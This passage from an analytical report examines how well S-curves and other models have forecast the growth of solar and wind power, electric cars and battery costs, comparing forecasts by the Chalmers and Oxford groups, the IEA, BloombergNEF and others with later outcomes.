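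The rush exaggerates this fall, because developers finished some projects in early 2025 that would otherwise have come later. BloombergNEF's figures for China are 383 GW in 2025 and 243 GW in 2026, an average of 313 GW, while the IEA's figures imply about 330 GW for 2024. On this rough comparison, China's additions have stopped growing and perhaps slipped a little.

BloombergNEF's numbers imply that annual solar additions outside China will grow 15%, from 272 GW in 2025 to 313 GW in 2026. Since December 2025, it has cut its forecast for China by 98 GW and slightly raised its forecast for everywhere else. pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) reports that SolarPower Europe does not consider the decline a structural slowdown. As an industry association, SolarPower Europe has an interest in saying so, but the regional figures support its view.

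BloombergNEF's analysts are gloomier, and Joule Post quotes them as saying that major markets are "hitting saturation". Solar panels in the same region all produce most of their power around midday, so each new panel lowers the price of the power from the others. Grid operators increasingly have to switch panels off when there is too much power (curtailment). The fixed prices had protected Chinese developers from this. According to BloombergNEF, the policy change was a response to saturation, so the two explanations overlap.

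Hansen and colleagues had named falling midday prices as one of four possible reasons for a ceiling. They may have been right that these prices would limit solar power's growth, but at a level roughly ten times higher than they predicted.

A third possibility is that solar power is still worth having but the grid can't deliver it. S&P Global names grid bottlenecks as a central constraint. De l'Epine treats curtailment as a problem that countries can solve with storage, stronger grids and links to their neighbours. A shortage of panels is not the cause, since some distributors in Europe are selling them off cheaply after developers cancelled or delayed projects.

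Fitting a curve will not settle which explanation is right. If 2025 turns out to be the year of fastest growth, a logistic curve puts the ceiling at twice that year's capacity, or between 5,000 and 6,000 GW. If instead k is 0.25 per year, about the rate at which capacity has grown since 2015, and the slower growth of 2026 is the first sign of the ceiling, the same equation gives about 10,000 GW. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the IEA expects 3,600 GW of additions between 2026 and 2031. That would bring the total to about 6,500 GW before retirements, with no sign of growth stopping.

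Where and when additions recover will provide better evidence. If the fall is mainly a pause after the rush, China should rebound in 2027 or 2028, once developers have adjusted to the auctions. The IEA doubts that China will rebound fully, and expects its additions of all renewables in 2031 to be 13% below the 2025 level (Kizhakedath, 2026, *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent*).

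If the cause is saturation, growth should slow in each country as solar power's share of electricity rises, whatever the country's policies. SolarPower Europe forecasts that additions in 2026 will grow by about 3% in Europe, where midday surpluses are already common, and by 48% in the Middle East and Africa. This is only weak evidence of saturation, because a small market can grow quickly for many other reasons.

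If the grid is limiting solar growth, midday power should be nearly worthless in some places while neighbouring regions still pay well for it, and installations should rise again once new power lines are built. Batteries would help whether or not the grid is the limit, because they move midday power to the evening. If a country adds a lot of storage and its solar installations then pick up again, the ceiling on its solar capacity was never fixed.

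## Policy-driven growth: wind and solar country by country

World solar capacity is the combined capacity of countries that started at different times and under different policies. A research group around Jessica Jewell at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and Aleh Cherp at Central European University in Vienna works from national records, which look much less like a smooth S than the world total does. The group's solar forecasts are far lower than those from Wagenvoort and others at Oxford.

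### Measuring the steepest slope

Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, studied the 60 largest electricity markets, which produce about 95% of the world's electricity. They did not try to estimate where growth would stop. They measured the fastest growth each country had reached, which on a logistic curve is the slope at the inflection point:

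G = kL/4

Here G is the percentage of a country's total electricity supply that wind or solar power adds in a year.

Using G does not fully avoid the problem of the unknown ceiling. The two curves in the earlier example begin the same way, but G is 10 for one and about 2.2 for the other, so it cannot be estimated from early data either. Once a country has passed the steepest stretch, however, the data include that stretch. A fit that puts L too low also tends to put k too high, and the two errors partly cancel in G. Cherp and colleagues therefore measured G only where growth had stopped accelerating. They were surprised to find that it had done so in most countries where wind or solar power had passed 1% of electricity production.

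The typical maximum growth rate was 0.8% of supply a year for onshore wind (0.6 to 1.1% for the middle half of countries) and 0.6% for solar power (0.4 to 0.9%). *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, the researchers' own article for the Breakthrough Institute, reports highs of 2.6% a year for wind in Ireland and 1.8% for solar power in Chile. Large countries rarely exceeded 1.5% for wind or 1.1% for solar. By comparison, in half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C, solar power grows by more than 1.4% of supply a year worldwide.

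Countries that started later generally moved through the early stages faster but had not reached higher maximum growth rates. Solar power seemed to grow more slowly in late starters, with or without controls for sunshine, income and fossil fuel exports. Cherp suggests in Chalmers University of Technology's *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change* that whatever delayed these countries, such as vested interests or weak institutions, also slows them once they start.

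The comparison may be biased because it left out late starters that were still accelerating. These countries had not yet reached a maximum growth rate that could be measured, but they were the most likely to set new records. Early fits also tend to put the inflection point near the present, so a country whose growth had only paused could appear to have passed its peak.

### Growth in pulses

The group's later work found that many countries had indeed only paused. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, describe the following sequence:

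1. In the formative phase, growth is small and erratic.
2. After take-off, growth accelerates, but only until the technology supplies about 3% of a country's electricity.
3. A long phase of roughly steady growth follows, made up of pulses of acceleration and deceleration. The average over these pulses, which the researchers call the cruising speed, is about 0.7 percentage points of electricity supply a year. The middle half of countries range from 0.4 to 1.5 for wind and from 0.3 to 1.9 for solar.

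Growth eventually slows for good, but few national records show when.

*Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, a second paper by the same four researchers (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues), explains how to detect the phases. An algorithm identifies take-off as the first lasting upward break in the trend. The median share of electricity at take-off was 0.8% for onshore wind and 1% for solar power. To find pulses, the researchers use the instability of L, the fitted ceiling. They cut each record off at successive years and fit a logistic curve each time. A new pulse has begun if the latest observation rises above half of the ceiling and later drops back below half because the ceiling has moved up.

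Long-term forecasts depend heavily on the assumed pattern of growth. Suppose wind power supplies 3% of a country's electricity and is adding 0.9 percentage points a year, its fastest growth so far. If this is the inflection point of a logistic curve, wind's share will level off at 6%. If wind power instead keeps growing by 30% a year, it will exceed the country's entire current electricity supply within 14 years. If it adds a steady 0.7 points a year, its share will reach 17% after 20 years.

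Jakhmola and colleagues report that measures based on these phases did better in hindcasts than year-on-year trends or the parameters of fitted S-curves. This makes sense if growth comes in pulses, because a yearly trend changes with every pulse, while an average over several pulses does not.

The best evidence for pulses comes from European wind power. In *Re-accelerating wind power in Europe*, Vetier, Vinichenko and colleagues (2026) found that onshore wind departed strongly from an S-curve in 16 of the 18 largest EU countries. The first acceleration ended when wind supplied about 4% of electricity, as governments withdrew or weakened their support. Growth picked up again in 13 countries, usually after support returned, though several pulses since 2020 were probably due more to better market conditions than to policy. Later peaks in growth were about as high as the first, and the cruising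 speed was about a quarter below the first peak.

Policy does not explain every pulse of growth equally well. China's wind installations doubled in 2023, two years after the country finished phasing out fixed prices for wind power, according to REN21's *Renewables 2024* (2024).

### Do the front-runners set a limit for the world?

Jakhmola and colleagues also conclude that peak growth in front-runner countries is a reliable upper bound for the world. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, because the world's growth rate is roughly an average of national rates, weighted by electricity supply, and so cannot exceed the fastest country's rate at the time. But forecasting with this bound also requires assuming that no country will grow much faster than the front-runners already have.

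Solar power's recent growth casts doubt on that assumption. Solar generation rose by 600 TWh worldwide in 2025, roughly 2% of the world's electricity supply. One year's growth is noisier than the slope of a fitted curve, but 2% is nearly twice the 1.1% that large countries rarely exceeded in the 2021 study, and about the same as Chile's record. A bound based on the large countries would have failed within four years, and one based on Chile would barely have held, if at all. The fastest countries have since sped up, which raises the bound, so it is more useful for checking extreme scenarios than as a fixed limit.

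In 2021, Jakhmola, from the same group, fitted a Gompertz curve to world solar capacity divided by electricity supply in *Can we predict the future growth of renewables based on past trends?* The forecast was that annual additions would stabilize soon after 2030 at about 7 megawatts per TWh of supply, or some 210 GW a year at today's supply. Actual additions were already more than twice that in 2023 and more than three times that in 2025. Jakhmola was encouraged that the curve agreed with BloombergNEF's projections and two of the IEA's scenarios, but all of them were too low.

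### The "computational time machine"

The group's newer method, PROLONG, comes from the *Probabilistic projections* paper. In Maintworld's *AI “Time Machine” Refines Renewable Energy Forecasting*, Jakhmola calls it a "computational time machine" because the researchers could feed it old data and see whether it predicted what came next. It works as follows:

1. Simulate 13,000 artificial worlds, each with 150 countries of realistic sizes. Every country takes off in its own year and then follows either a logistic curve or the sum of two logistic curves, the second of which represents a later pulse. Random noise is added to both.
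2. Cut the national records off at various dates and fit a logistic curve to each. Record k and G for the countries that are past half of their fitted ceilings, as well as how many such countries there are and how much of the world market they make up.
3. Train a machine-learning algorithm to predict the whole world's k and G from these figures.
4. Give the algorithm the real national data, and use the k and G it predicts to extend a logistic curve from the current global level.

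The global forecast is therefore still a logistic curve with a ceiling of L = 4G/k, but k and G come from countries that are further along. Jakhmola and colleagues warn against treating the ceiling as a firm estimate.

For their main test they used data up to 2015 to forecast shares of world electricity in 2023:

| Method | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| PROLONG, median (middle half of forecasts) | 7.8% (7.1–8.8%) | 4.8% (3.6–6.3%) |
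| Exponential curve fitted to global data | 13% | 12% |
| Logistic curve fitted to global data | 5% | 1.5% |
| Actual | 7% | 5.3% |

PROLONG's forecasts were about 11% too high for wind and 9% too low for solar, far closer than those of either curve. The wind outcome fell just outside the middle half of the forecasts, which should happen half the time. PROLONG also had smaller errors than the simpler methods for nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones.

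The test was not entirely blind, because the researchers tried versions trained with and without second pulses for each technology and kept the one with the best hindcasts. The exponential curve was also a weak benchmark for solar power, since continuing the 2015 growth rate would have put solar capacity within about 10% of the actual figure for 2023.

PROLONG's median forecast for onshore wind is 13.4% of world electricity in 2030 and 26% in 2050. For solar it is 12.3% in 2030 and 21% in 2050, with a 5% chance of exceeding 18% in 2030. At the 2023 UN climate conference, governments pledged to triple renewable capacity by 2030, a target that Jakhmola and colleagues put near the 95th percentile of their forecasts.

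The solar forecast already looks too low. Its median path, with a ceiling of 21% and a takeover time of 20 years, implies that solar power would supply about 7% of world electricity in 2025 and that its share would grow by at most about 1.2 percentage points a year. Solar power supplied about 9% in 2025. However, the researchers say that industry forecasts based on planned projects are usually more accurate over periods of less than five years.

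### Wind power

Wind fits the group's account better than solar does. World wind capacity grew from 433 GW at the end of 2015 to 1,136 GW at the end of 2024, according to GWEC's *Global Wind Report 2025* (2025). That is about 11% a year, compared with 29% for solar power. Jakhmola and colleagues detect an inflection point in the global record for onshore wind but not for solar.

Even so, wind power has far outgrown the low ceiling in Rypdal's fit. Extrapolating the older growth rate has not worked either. *One hundred percent renewable energy generation in 2030* (2021) projected that wind and solar power would keep growing exponentially, but noted that wind had already fallen behind that trend in the previous four years. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) still assumes that wind will grow by 20% a year, in line with its longer history.

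Cost is one reason for the contrast. Onshore wind power in Europe became 68% cheaper between 2010 and 2021, but costs then roughly levelled off, according to Ember's *European Electricity Review 2025* (2025). Inflation and supply problems affected wind especially badly because projects take a long time and need a lot of money up front. Baumgärtner thinks wind may soon reach its lowest possible cost, while solar will probably keep getting cheaper.

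Forecasters have recently been too optimistic about wind. In February 2024 the industry association WindEurope forecast that Europe would have 500 GW of wind capacity by 2030 (S&P Global, 2024). Europe added 19.1 GW in 2025 and ended the year with 304 GW, according to Serbia Energy's *Europe's wind power expansion in 2025*. To reach 500 GW by 2030, it would have to add 39 GW a year, about twice as much as in 2025.

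Offshore wind has done worse. In October 2025 the IEA cut its forecast for growth in offshore capacity up to 2030 by 27% worldwide and by 24% in Europe, according to S&P Global (2025). It removed 57 GW of wind power, onshore and offshore, from its US forecast. The United States had suspended offshore leasing and was ending tax credits early, policy changes that a curve fitted to past installations could not have predicted.

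Wagenvoort's pooled method gives a median of about 5 PWh of wind power a year in 2050, with a 90% interval from 4 to 17 PWh. The median is below many climate scenarios and is roughly what the world would get if annual additions stayed at their 2024 level of 117 GW. If turbines last 25 years, that rate leads to a fleet of about 2,900 GW, which would produce about 5.5 PWh a year at the EU's 2025 output per gigawatt.

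### Where the two groups disagree

The Chalmers group forecasts shares of electricity and Wagenvoort forecasts output, so comparing them requires an assumption about total supply. The table uses 60 PWh for 2050, about twice today's level.

| Output in 2050 | Chalmers group, median (90% interval) | Wagenvoort, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Wind (onshore only for Chalmers) | 15 PWh (10–28) | 5 PWh (4–17) |
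| Solar | 12 PWh (6–28) | 80 PWh (13–470) |

The Chalmers group is more optimistic than Wagenvoort about wind but less optimistic about solar power, for which even the top of its interval is well below Wagenvoort's median. The forecasts probably differ because Wagenvoort extrapolates the global record, in which growth has slowed for wind but not for solar. The Chalmers group starts from national records, in which growth has slowed for both in many countries.

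Demand explains part of the gap. Solar power can produce 80 PWh only if electricity replaces most of the fuel people now burn for heat and transport, and total supply would then be well above 60 PWh. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (2026), an Oxford working paper, warns against treating shares, stocks and annual additions as interchangeable.

Oxford's solar forecasts have also been too high at times. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) extended the trend and projected that solar power would supply 20% of all the world's energy in 2027, though it called this figure "only an extrapolation". The projection will miss by a wide margin, since solar power supplied about 9% of electricity in 2025, and electricity is only part of energy use.

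Solar installations up to 2030 will be an informative test of PROLONG. If the world adds 550 GW a year, about the level of 2026, and total electricity supply grows to 34 PWh, solar power will supply about 16% of electricity in 2030, well above PROLONG's median. Annual additions would have to fall to about half their present level or less to match that median.

Level annual additions would not prove Oxford right, though. Percentage growth on an S-curve is faster in the early years, so the 14% average annual growth behind Wagenvoort's median should mean adding well over 800 GW a year by 2030. SolarPower Europe's forecast for that year is roughly consistent with this, but the lower forecasts from the IEA and BloombergNEF are not. If the lower forecasts are right, the Chalmers group will have been right that growth becomes steady but wrong about how fast it would be.

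PROLONG's median projection for onshore wind alone works out to about 4.6 PWh in 2030, close to what Wagenvoort expects from all wind power in 2050. Reaching that level by 2030 would require adding very roughly 170 GW a year, about 50% more than in 2024. If additions stay near the 2024 level of 117 GW, Wagenvoort's forecast will look more accurate.

Later peaks in European wind power growth were about as high as the first, which is why a cruising speed is useful there. But Jakhmola and colleagues also found countries where wind or solar power grew faster after the first pulse, including China, Australia, Greece and the Netherlands. If solar power keeps getting cheaper, this could become common, and past peaks would then be a poor guide to future ones. National records will show whether each solar pulse is bigger than the last. The most important case is China, where a later peak above 2025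 installations would be strong evidence against applying the European wind pattern to solar.

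## Share of sales and share of the fleet: electric vehicles

A forecast for electric cars can refer to their share of new car sales or their share of all cars on the road. Cars last a long time, so the share of sales can be five times the share of cars on the road. Sources also differ in what they count as electric. The IEA includes plug-in hybrids, which have a combustion engine as well as a battery that drivers can charge from the grid. Others count only cars that run entirely on batteries.

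### Why the fleet lags behind sales

Suppose a country has 100 million cars, and each year its drivers buy 6 million new ones and scrap the 6 million oldest. The electric share of sales follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and k = 0.4 per year. If r is the fraction of the fleet that drivers replace each year, here 0.06, adding up all the electric cars sold so far gives their share of the fleet:

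F(t) = (r/k)·ln(1 + exp(k(t − t0)))

The formula holds until the first electric cars wear out.

| Years before or after sales reach 50% | Electric share of sales | Electric share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 before | 12% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 5 after | 88% | 32% |
| 10 after | 98% | 60% |

Electric cars reach 50% of the fleet about eight years after they reach 50% of sales. When the switch is faster, the fleet share is further behind the sales share at that point, because fewer electric cars have accumulated. With k = 0.8, only 5% of the fleet is electric when sales reach 50%.

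Real countries show a similar gap between share of sales and share of the fleet. According to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), electric cars made up almost 55% of sales in China in 2025 but about 13% of the fleet. In Norway they were 97% of sales and a little over a third of the fleet. Worldwide, they were 25% of sales and 5% of the fleet. In Germany, battery-only cars had 19.1% of the market in 2025, according to the economic research institute DIW. The European Alternative Fuels Observatory's *Germany’s BEV Fleet Surpasses 2 Million Units* (2026) counts 2.03 million of them at the start of 2026. That is 4.1% of the German fleet, which the Umweltbundesamt's *Entwicklung der Pkw im Bestand nach Kraftstoffart* (2026) puts at 49.5 million cars.

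Carmakers care about the electric share of sales, while oil producers and grid operators care about the share of the fleet. A headline such as "30% electric by 2030" could refer to either. The electric share of world sales would only have to rise slightly from the 29% that the IEA expects for 2026. The fleet would not reach 30% until about the middle of 2030 even if every car sold from January 2026 onwards were electric.

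### Forecasts that were too low and targets that were too high

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) made one of the largest underestimates. In 2015 it forecast about 46 million electric cars on the world's roads in 2040, and a year later it raised the forecast to 266 million. By the end of 2025, China alone had about 44 million, and the IEA's figures imply roughly 75 million worldwide.

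In 2014 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) projected that plug-in cars would have about 2% of the American market in 2040. They had about 10% in 2025. Like many of the IEA's scenarios, the projection assumed that existing laws would not change, so it left out later subsidies. This omission explains only part of the error, since the share was still 6 to 7% in the months after federal tax credits ended.

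BloombergNEF took electric cars seriously earlier than most, largely because batteries were getting cheaper, but it also underestimated sales. In 2018 it forecast sales of 11 million in 2025, and the actual figure was about 21 million. In 2019 the IEA's main scenario had sales reaching 23 million in 2030, a level the agency now expects in 2026.

Early targets were too high. In 2011 President Obama set a goal of one million electric cars on American roads by 2015. The Department of Energy supported the goal by adding up carmakers' production plans, including more than 200,000 cars from Fisker, a start-up that went bankrupt after building fewer than 3,000. The country had about 400,000 electric cars by the end of 2015 and reached a million in 2018. The Renault-Nissan alliance aimed to sell 1.5 million by the end of 2016 but sold about 425,000.

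| Published | Forecaster | Forecast or target | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | US government | 1 million cars in the US fleet by 2015 | About 400,000 |
| 2011 | Renault-Nissan | 1.5 million of its own cars sold by the end of 2016 | About 425,000 |
| 2014 | EIA | About 2% of US sales in 2040 | About 10% in 2025 |
| 2015 | OPEC | 46 million cars in the world fleet in 2040 | Roughly 75 million in 2025 |
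| 2018 | BloombergNEF | 11 million sold worldwide in 2025 | About 21 million |
| 2019 | IEA | 23 million sold worldwide in 2030 | About 23 million expected in 2026 |
| 2025 | IEA | About a quarter of world sales in 2025 | 25% |

The American goal was two and a half times the actual number, but the fleet was growing so fast that it reached the goal only three years after the target date. The IEA's 2019 scenario was closer in percentage terms, but its timing was four years too late.

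None of these figures came from an S-curve fitted to sales. The two targets reflected what politicians and companies hoped to achieve, and they show that a factory's planned output poorly predicts how many people will buy the cars.

### RethinkX and the driverless taxi

In *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030*, a report for their think tank RethinkX, Arbib and Seba (2017) made the much bolder forecast that fleets of self-driving electric taxis would provide 95% of US passenger miles "within 10 years of the widespread regulatory approval of AVs" (autonomous vehicles). By AVs they meant cars at Level 5, the highest level of automation, which need no human intervention. They thought 2021 was the most likely year for approval, and their summary dates the 95% figure to 2030.

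Adoption can also be measured by share of passenger miles. Arbib and Seba expected privately owned combustion cars to be 40% of the vehicles left in 2030 but to provide only 5% of passenger miles.

*Rethinking Transportation 2020–2030* based its forecast on cost. A private car sits idle 96% of the time, but the report expected a driverless taxi to be in use 40% of the time and to last 500,000 miles. It calculated that a ride would cost 16 cents a mile in 2021, compared with 65 cents for buying and running a new combustion car, and assumed that this difference would outweigh everything else people care about in a car. It described the result as an S-curve but had no data on driverless taxi use to fit one to.

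The IEA reports that driverless taxis were operating commercially in more than 20 cities by May 2026, mainly in China and the United States. They work only in areas that their operators have chosen and mapped, so they fall short of Level 5. The ten-year period in Arbib and Seba's forecast has therefore not begun, by their definition. If widespread approval came at the start of 2027, nobody could say whether the forecast was right until 2037.

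The parts of the forecast that have dates are easier to judge. Approval of driverless vehicles did not come in 2021, and driverless taxis will not account for 95% of American passenger miles within the next four years. Arbib and Seba also expected world oil demand to fall by 30 million barrels a day between 2020 and 2030. The IEA estimates that electric vehicles of all kinds displaced 1.7 million barrels a day in 2025 and will displace about 5 million in 2030.

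RethinkX's *Transport-as-a-Service*, a web page about the same forecast, gives the ten-year period after approval but not the 2030 date. The claim about when regulators would approve the cars was wrong, but the claim about how fast people would switch afterwards is untested, so the two should be scored separately. People could also disagree about when the ten years start, because "widespread" is vague. Arbib and Seba expected dense, expensive cities such as San Francisco to switch first, so the share of travel that driverless taxis have there by the early 2030s could provide an earlier test.

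### Four national curves

The table compares the latest sales shares with those for 2025. The recent figures for Norway and the United States exclude plug-in hybrids.

| Country | 2025 | Latest | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 97% | 97.7% (November 2026) | Close to one logistic curve |
| China | Almost 55% | 70.2% (November 2026) | Fast, then slower from 2025 |
| Germany | About 30% | 50.0% (November 2026) | Two pulses with a slump between them |
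| United States | About 10% | 6.5% (third quarter of 2026) | A plateau, then a fall |

Norway comes closest to the textbook S-curve. Its electric share rose from 22% in 2015 to 80% in 2021, according to figures that Wagenvoort cites. With a ceiling of 100%, those two numbers imply k = 0.44 per year and a share of 96% in 2025, a percentage point below the actual figure. The forecast would have been easy because Norway had set a target of selling only zero-emission cars by 2025, which made 100% a natural ceiling, and because it exempted battery cars from its heavy purchase taxes throughout the period. It is now phasing out the exemption, which is due to end in 2028. Battery cars still took 97.7% of the market in November 2026, as *Gut 20.000 neue E-Autos* (2026) reports.

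The electric share of car sales in China rose by about 10 percentage points a year from 2020 to 2024, but by only about 6 points in 2025. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% should be steepest around 50%, so this slowdown came too early. It happened partly because several cities temporarily halted a trade-in subsidy in July 2025, when electric sales fell 10% from the month before. Differences among buyers may also matter. Electric cars have replaced nearly all combustion models among small cars, but have only a little over 40% of the market for medium-sized cars, where they still cost more.

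Since then the electric share has risen while the number of electric cars sold has fallen. Retail sales of electric cars in China fell 13% from a year earlier to 10.1 million in the first eleven months of 2026, according to preliminary industry figures in 易车's *乘联会：11月1-30日乘用车零售169.3万辆 新能源渗透率70.2%* (2026). Sales of all cars fell 22%, so the electric share rose from 54% to 60%. Anyone who correctly forecast a rising share in China would still have been wrong to expect electric sales to grow.

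Factory figures differ again. Chinese carmakers' wholesale deliveries of electric cars, which include exports, rose 9%. *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (IEA, 2026) estimates that more than a million of the electric cars China exported over 18 months had not yet been recorded as sales in other countries. A curve fitted to production would count those unsold cars as adopted.

Germany's electric share of sales reached 31% in 2022, helped by purchase subsidies. The government reduced the subsidies at the end of that year and abruptly ended them at the end of 2023. In 2024 the share for battery cars alone dropped to 13.5%. Then tighter EU limits on carbon dioxide emissions, cheaper models and tax breaks for company cars brought the total electric share back to about 30% in 2025. In November 2026, with a new subsidy for private buyers, it reached 50.0%, according to the car industry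 association VDA's *Deutscher Pkw-Markt* (2026). An S-curve fitted in 2024 could easily have put the ceiling for sales at about a third of the market. Battery cars are still less than 6% of the German fleet.

In the United States, buyers rushed to use the federal tax credits before they ended in September 2025. Electric vehicle sales were almost 15% higher in the first nine months of that year than in the same months of 2024, then 45% lower in the last quarter. *EV Sales May Be Starting to Rebound in the U.S* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the share for battery cars recovered to 6.5% in the third quarter of 2026, the highest since the credits ended. *U.S. New Light-Duty Vehicle Sales Tilt Toward Conventional Hybrids* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites EIA figures that put the share at 6%, down from 10% a year earlier, and the share for conventional hybrids, which drivers cannot plug in, at 16%. The year-earlier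 figure includes the rush, so the comparison exaggerates the fall. Still, the American share has fallen, which a logistic curve never does.

Emission rules can also make sales change in steps. Electric car sales in Europe stagnated in 2024, then grew by more than 30% in 2025, when stricter EU limits took effect and carmakers brought out cheaper models to meet them. The United States instead weakened enforcement of its rules in July 2025 by abolishing the fines for missing its fuel economy standards.

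The effect of tariffs is less clear. About half of Indonesia's electric sales in 2025 came in the last quarter, because importers were trying to bring cars in before a tariff exemption ended. Mexico brought back its tariff on electric cars in October 2024, yet sales tripled the next year, with 85% of the cars coming from China. The United States has had a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars since 2024. This probably keeps out the cheapest models, but so few had been imported beforehand that the tariff's effect can't be measured from sales.

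Most of these changes shifted the timing of sales by months or a few years, and they don't show that the final level has changed. In China, nearly 70% of the battery cars sold in 2025 were already cheaper than comparable combustion cars before subsidies, so there is little reason for the share to fall far. The outlook is less clear in the United States, where buyers still paid almost a quarter more for a battery-powered SUV than for a combustion one in 2025, and SUVs make up more than three quarters of the market.

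### Fitted curves and their ceilings

Thomas Becker and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the Bass model to American electric cars in 2009. Because there were almost no sales to fit, they had to take the speed of adoption and the size of the market from other sources. They also assumed that drivers would buy cars without batteries and swap depleted batteries for charged ones at service stations. In their main forecast, electric cars made up 64% of US sales and 24% of the fleet in 2030. Better Place, the leading battery-swapping company, went bankrupt in 2013, and the forecast share of sales now looks unattainable.

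In 2023, the Rocky Mountain Institute (RMI), an American think tank that promotes clean energy, used S-curves to forecast that electric cars would make up 62 to 86% of world car sales in 2030. It reasoned that other countries would follow leaders such as China and the countries of northern Europe.

Wagenvoort reached a similar figure by fitting a logistic curve to world data from 2010 to 2024 and correcting for the fact that such fits usually put the ceiling too low. The corrected curve puts electric vehicles at about 70% of sales and more than 25% of the fleet in 2030. Wagenvoort presents these figures only as illustrations of the method.

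The electric share of world sales is already falling behind both forecasts. A logistic path from 20% in 2024 to 70% in 2030, with a ceiling of 100%, gives a share of about 27% in 2025 and 34% in 2026. The actual share was 25% in 2025, and the IEA expects 29% for 2026. To reach even the bottom of RMI's range, the share would now have to rise by about 8 percentage points a year, twice the recent pace.

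Wagenvoort's two projections are also hard to reconcile. For a quarter of the world's cars to be electric by the end of 2030, about 70% of cars sold from 2026 to 2030 would have to be electric. The projected sales share gets that high only in the last of those years. Fitting separate curves to sales and fleet allows this kind of contradiction. It would be safer to forecast sales and then calculate the fleet from them, as in the example at the start of this section.

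So far, a straight line describes world sales of electric cars better than an accelerating curve. According to the IEA, annual sales have risen by about 3.5 million in each of the past five years. If that continues and the total car market stays the same size, electric cars will make up about 46% of sales in 2030. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and the growth rate implied by the 2025 and 2026 shares gives 48%. The two forecasts for 2030 are close because the middle of a logistic curve is nearly straight.

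The two forecasts diverge later, and the IEA's outlook is lower than either. The IEA puts the electric share of world car sales in 2035 at 46% under current policies and 53% under stated ones, whereas the logistic curve gives about 71%. The agency expects the share to exceed 90% in both China and Europe by then, but thinks weak policies and a lack of chargers will keep it much lower elsewhere. That is possible, but the world share would then rise by only 2 to 3 percentage points a year, compared with about 4 now, and the IEA's earlier outlooks for electric cars were too low.

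### Right for the world, wrong for countries

The IEA's forecast that electric cars would make up about a quarter of world car sales in 2025 was almost exactly right, even though the United States withdrew its tax credits and parts of China interrupted their trade-in subsidy. However, adding the usual annual increase of 3.5 million to the previous year's sales would have given nearly the same answer.

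Forecasters have since revised their national figures in both directions. In 2025 BloombergNEF cut its forecast for the electric share of US car sales in 2030 from 48% to 27%. But the United States accounts for less than a fifth of the world's car sales, so the cut lowers the forecast world share by only about 4 percentage points.

In May 2026 the IEA expected electric car sales of 23 million for the year, or 28% of the world market, with further growth in China. By July it expected no growth in China, yet it raised its forecast of the world share to 29% and still expected total electric sales to rise by about 10%. One reason was that the whole Chinese car market had shrunk by over 20% in the first half of the year, which raised the electric share without extra electric sales. Another was higher oil prices after war broke out in the Middle East. Between March and June, electric sales in Australia,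 Brazil, India, South Korea and Vietnam were roughly double those of a year earlier.

National revisions and errors can both cancel out in this way. China's retail figures up to November suggest that even the lower forecast for the country was too high. In Germany, electric vehicle sales rose 43% over the same months, about twice the growth the IEA had expected for Europe as a whole.

Errors in country forecasts cancel out in the world total only if they are fairly independent and no single country dominates. China bought six in ten of the world's electric cars in 2025, so a 13% fall there removes about 1.7 million sales, twice Germany's electric car sales that year. Offsetting that takes strong growth in many smaller countries, and in 2026 expensive oil helped drive such growth in several of them at once. If oil becomes cheap again, sales in those countries could all fall short of forecasts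 together, and the world forecast would be too high as well.

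## Cost decline as a predictor: batteries

Many forecasters predict a technology's cost first and then its diffusion, as BloombergNEF did with batteries and electric cars. They do this because prices often fall at a fairly steady rate for decades, while the saturation level is hard to estimate from early sales. A forecaster who also knows the price at which the new technology beats the old one can use the price trend to estimate when that will happen. Each fall in cost makes the technology worth buying for more people, as in David's study of the mechanical reaper.

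### The experience curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright studied the cost of building aeroplanes and proposed that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This is the experience curve, or Wright's law:

C = C0·(Q/Q0)^(−b)

C is the cost of one unit, Q is the total amount produced so far, and C0 and Q0 are their starting values. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate is the percentage fall in cost per doubling, so b = 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%.

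Suppose batteries cost $100 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) when manufacturers have produced 1,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in total, and the learning rate is 20%, meaning that the cost falls by 20% each time cumulative output doubles. The cost falls to $80 at 2,000 GWh, $64 at 4,000 GWh and $51 at 8,000 GWh. How soon it does so depends on how fast cumulative output grows. These three doublings take nine years if cumulative output grows by 26% a year and 22 years if it grows by 10% a year.

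Lower prices also bring more sales, which add to cumulative output and lower the price again. The strength of this feedback depends on the buyers. If a 1% price cut raises annual sales by about ε%, then annual sales are proportional to C^(−ε), and cumulative output grows like this:

dQ/dt = a·Q^(b·ε)

Here a is a constant. Growth is exponential if b·ε = 1. With a 20% learning rate, this requires ε to be about 3.1, so a 10% price cut would have to raise sales by almost 40%. If ε is only 2, cumulative output grows as roughly the 2.8th power of time, much like the curve Rypdal proposed for solar power. Falling prices alone therefore don't guarantee exponential growth, and the equation doesn't show where growth will stop.

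### How accurate cost forecasts have been

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used six formulas to hindcast the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law was the most accurate. A generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year regardless of output, was a close second. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

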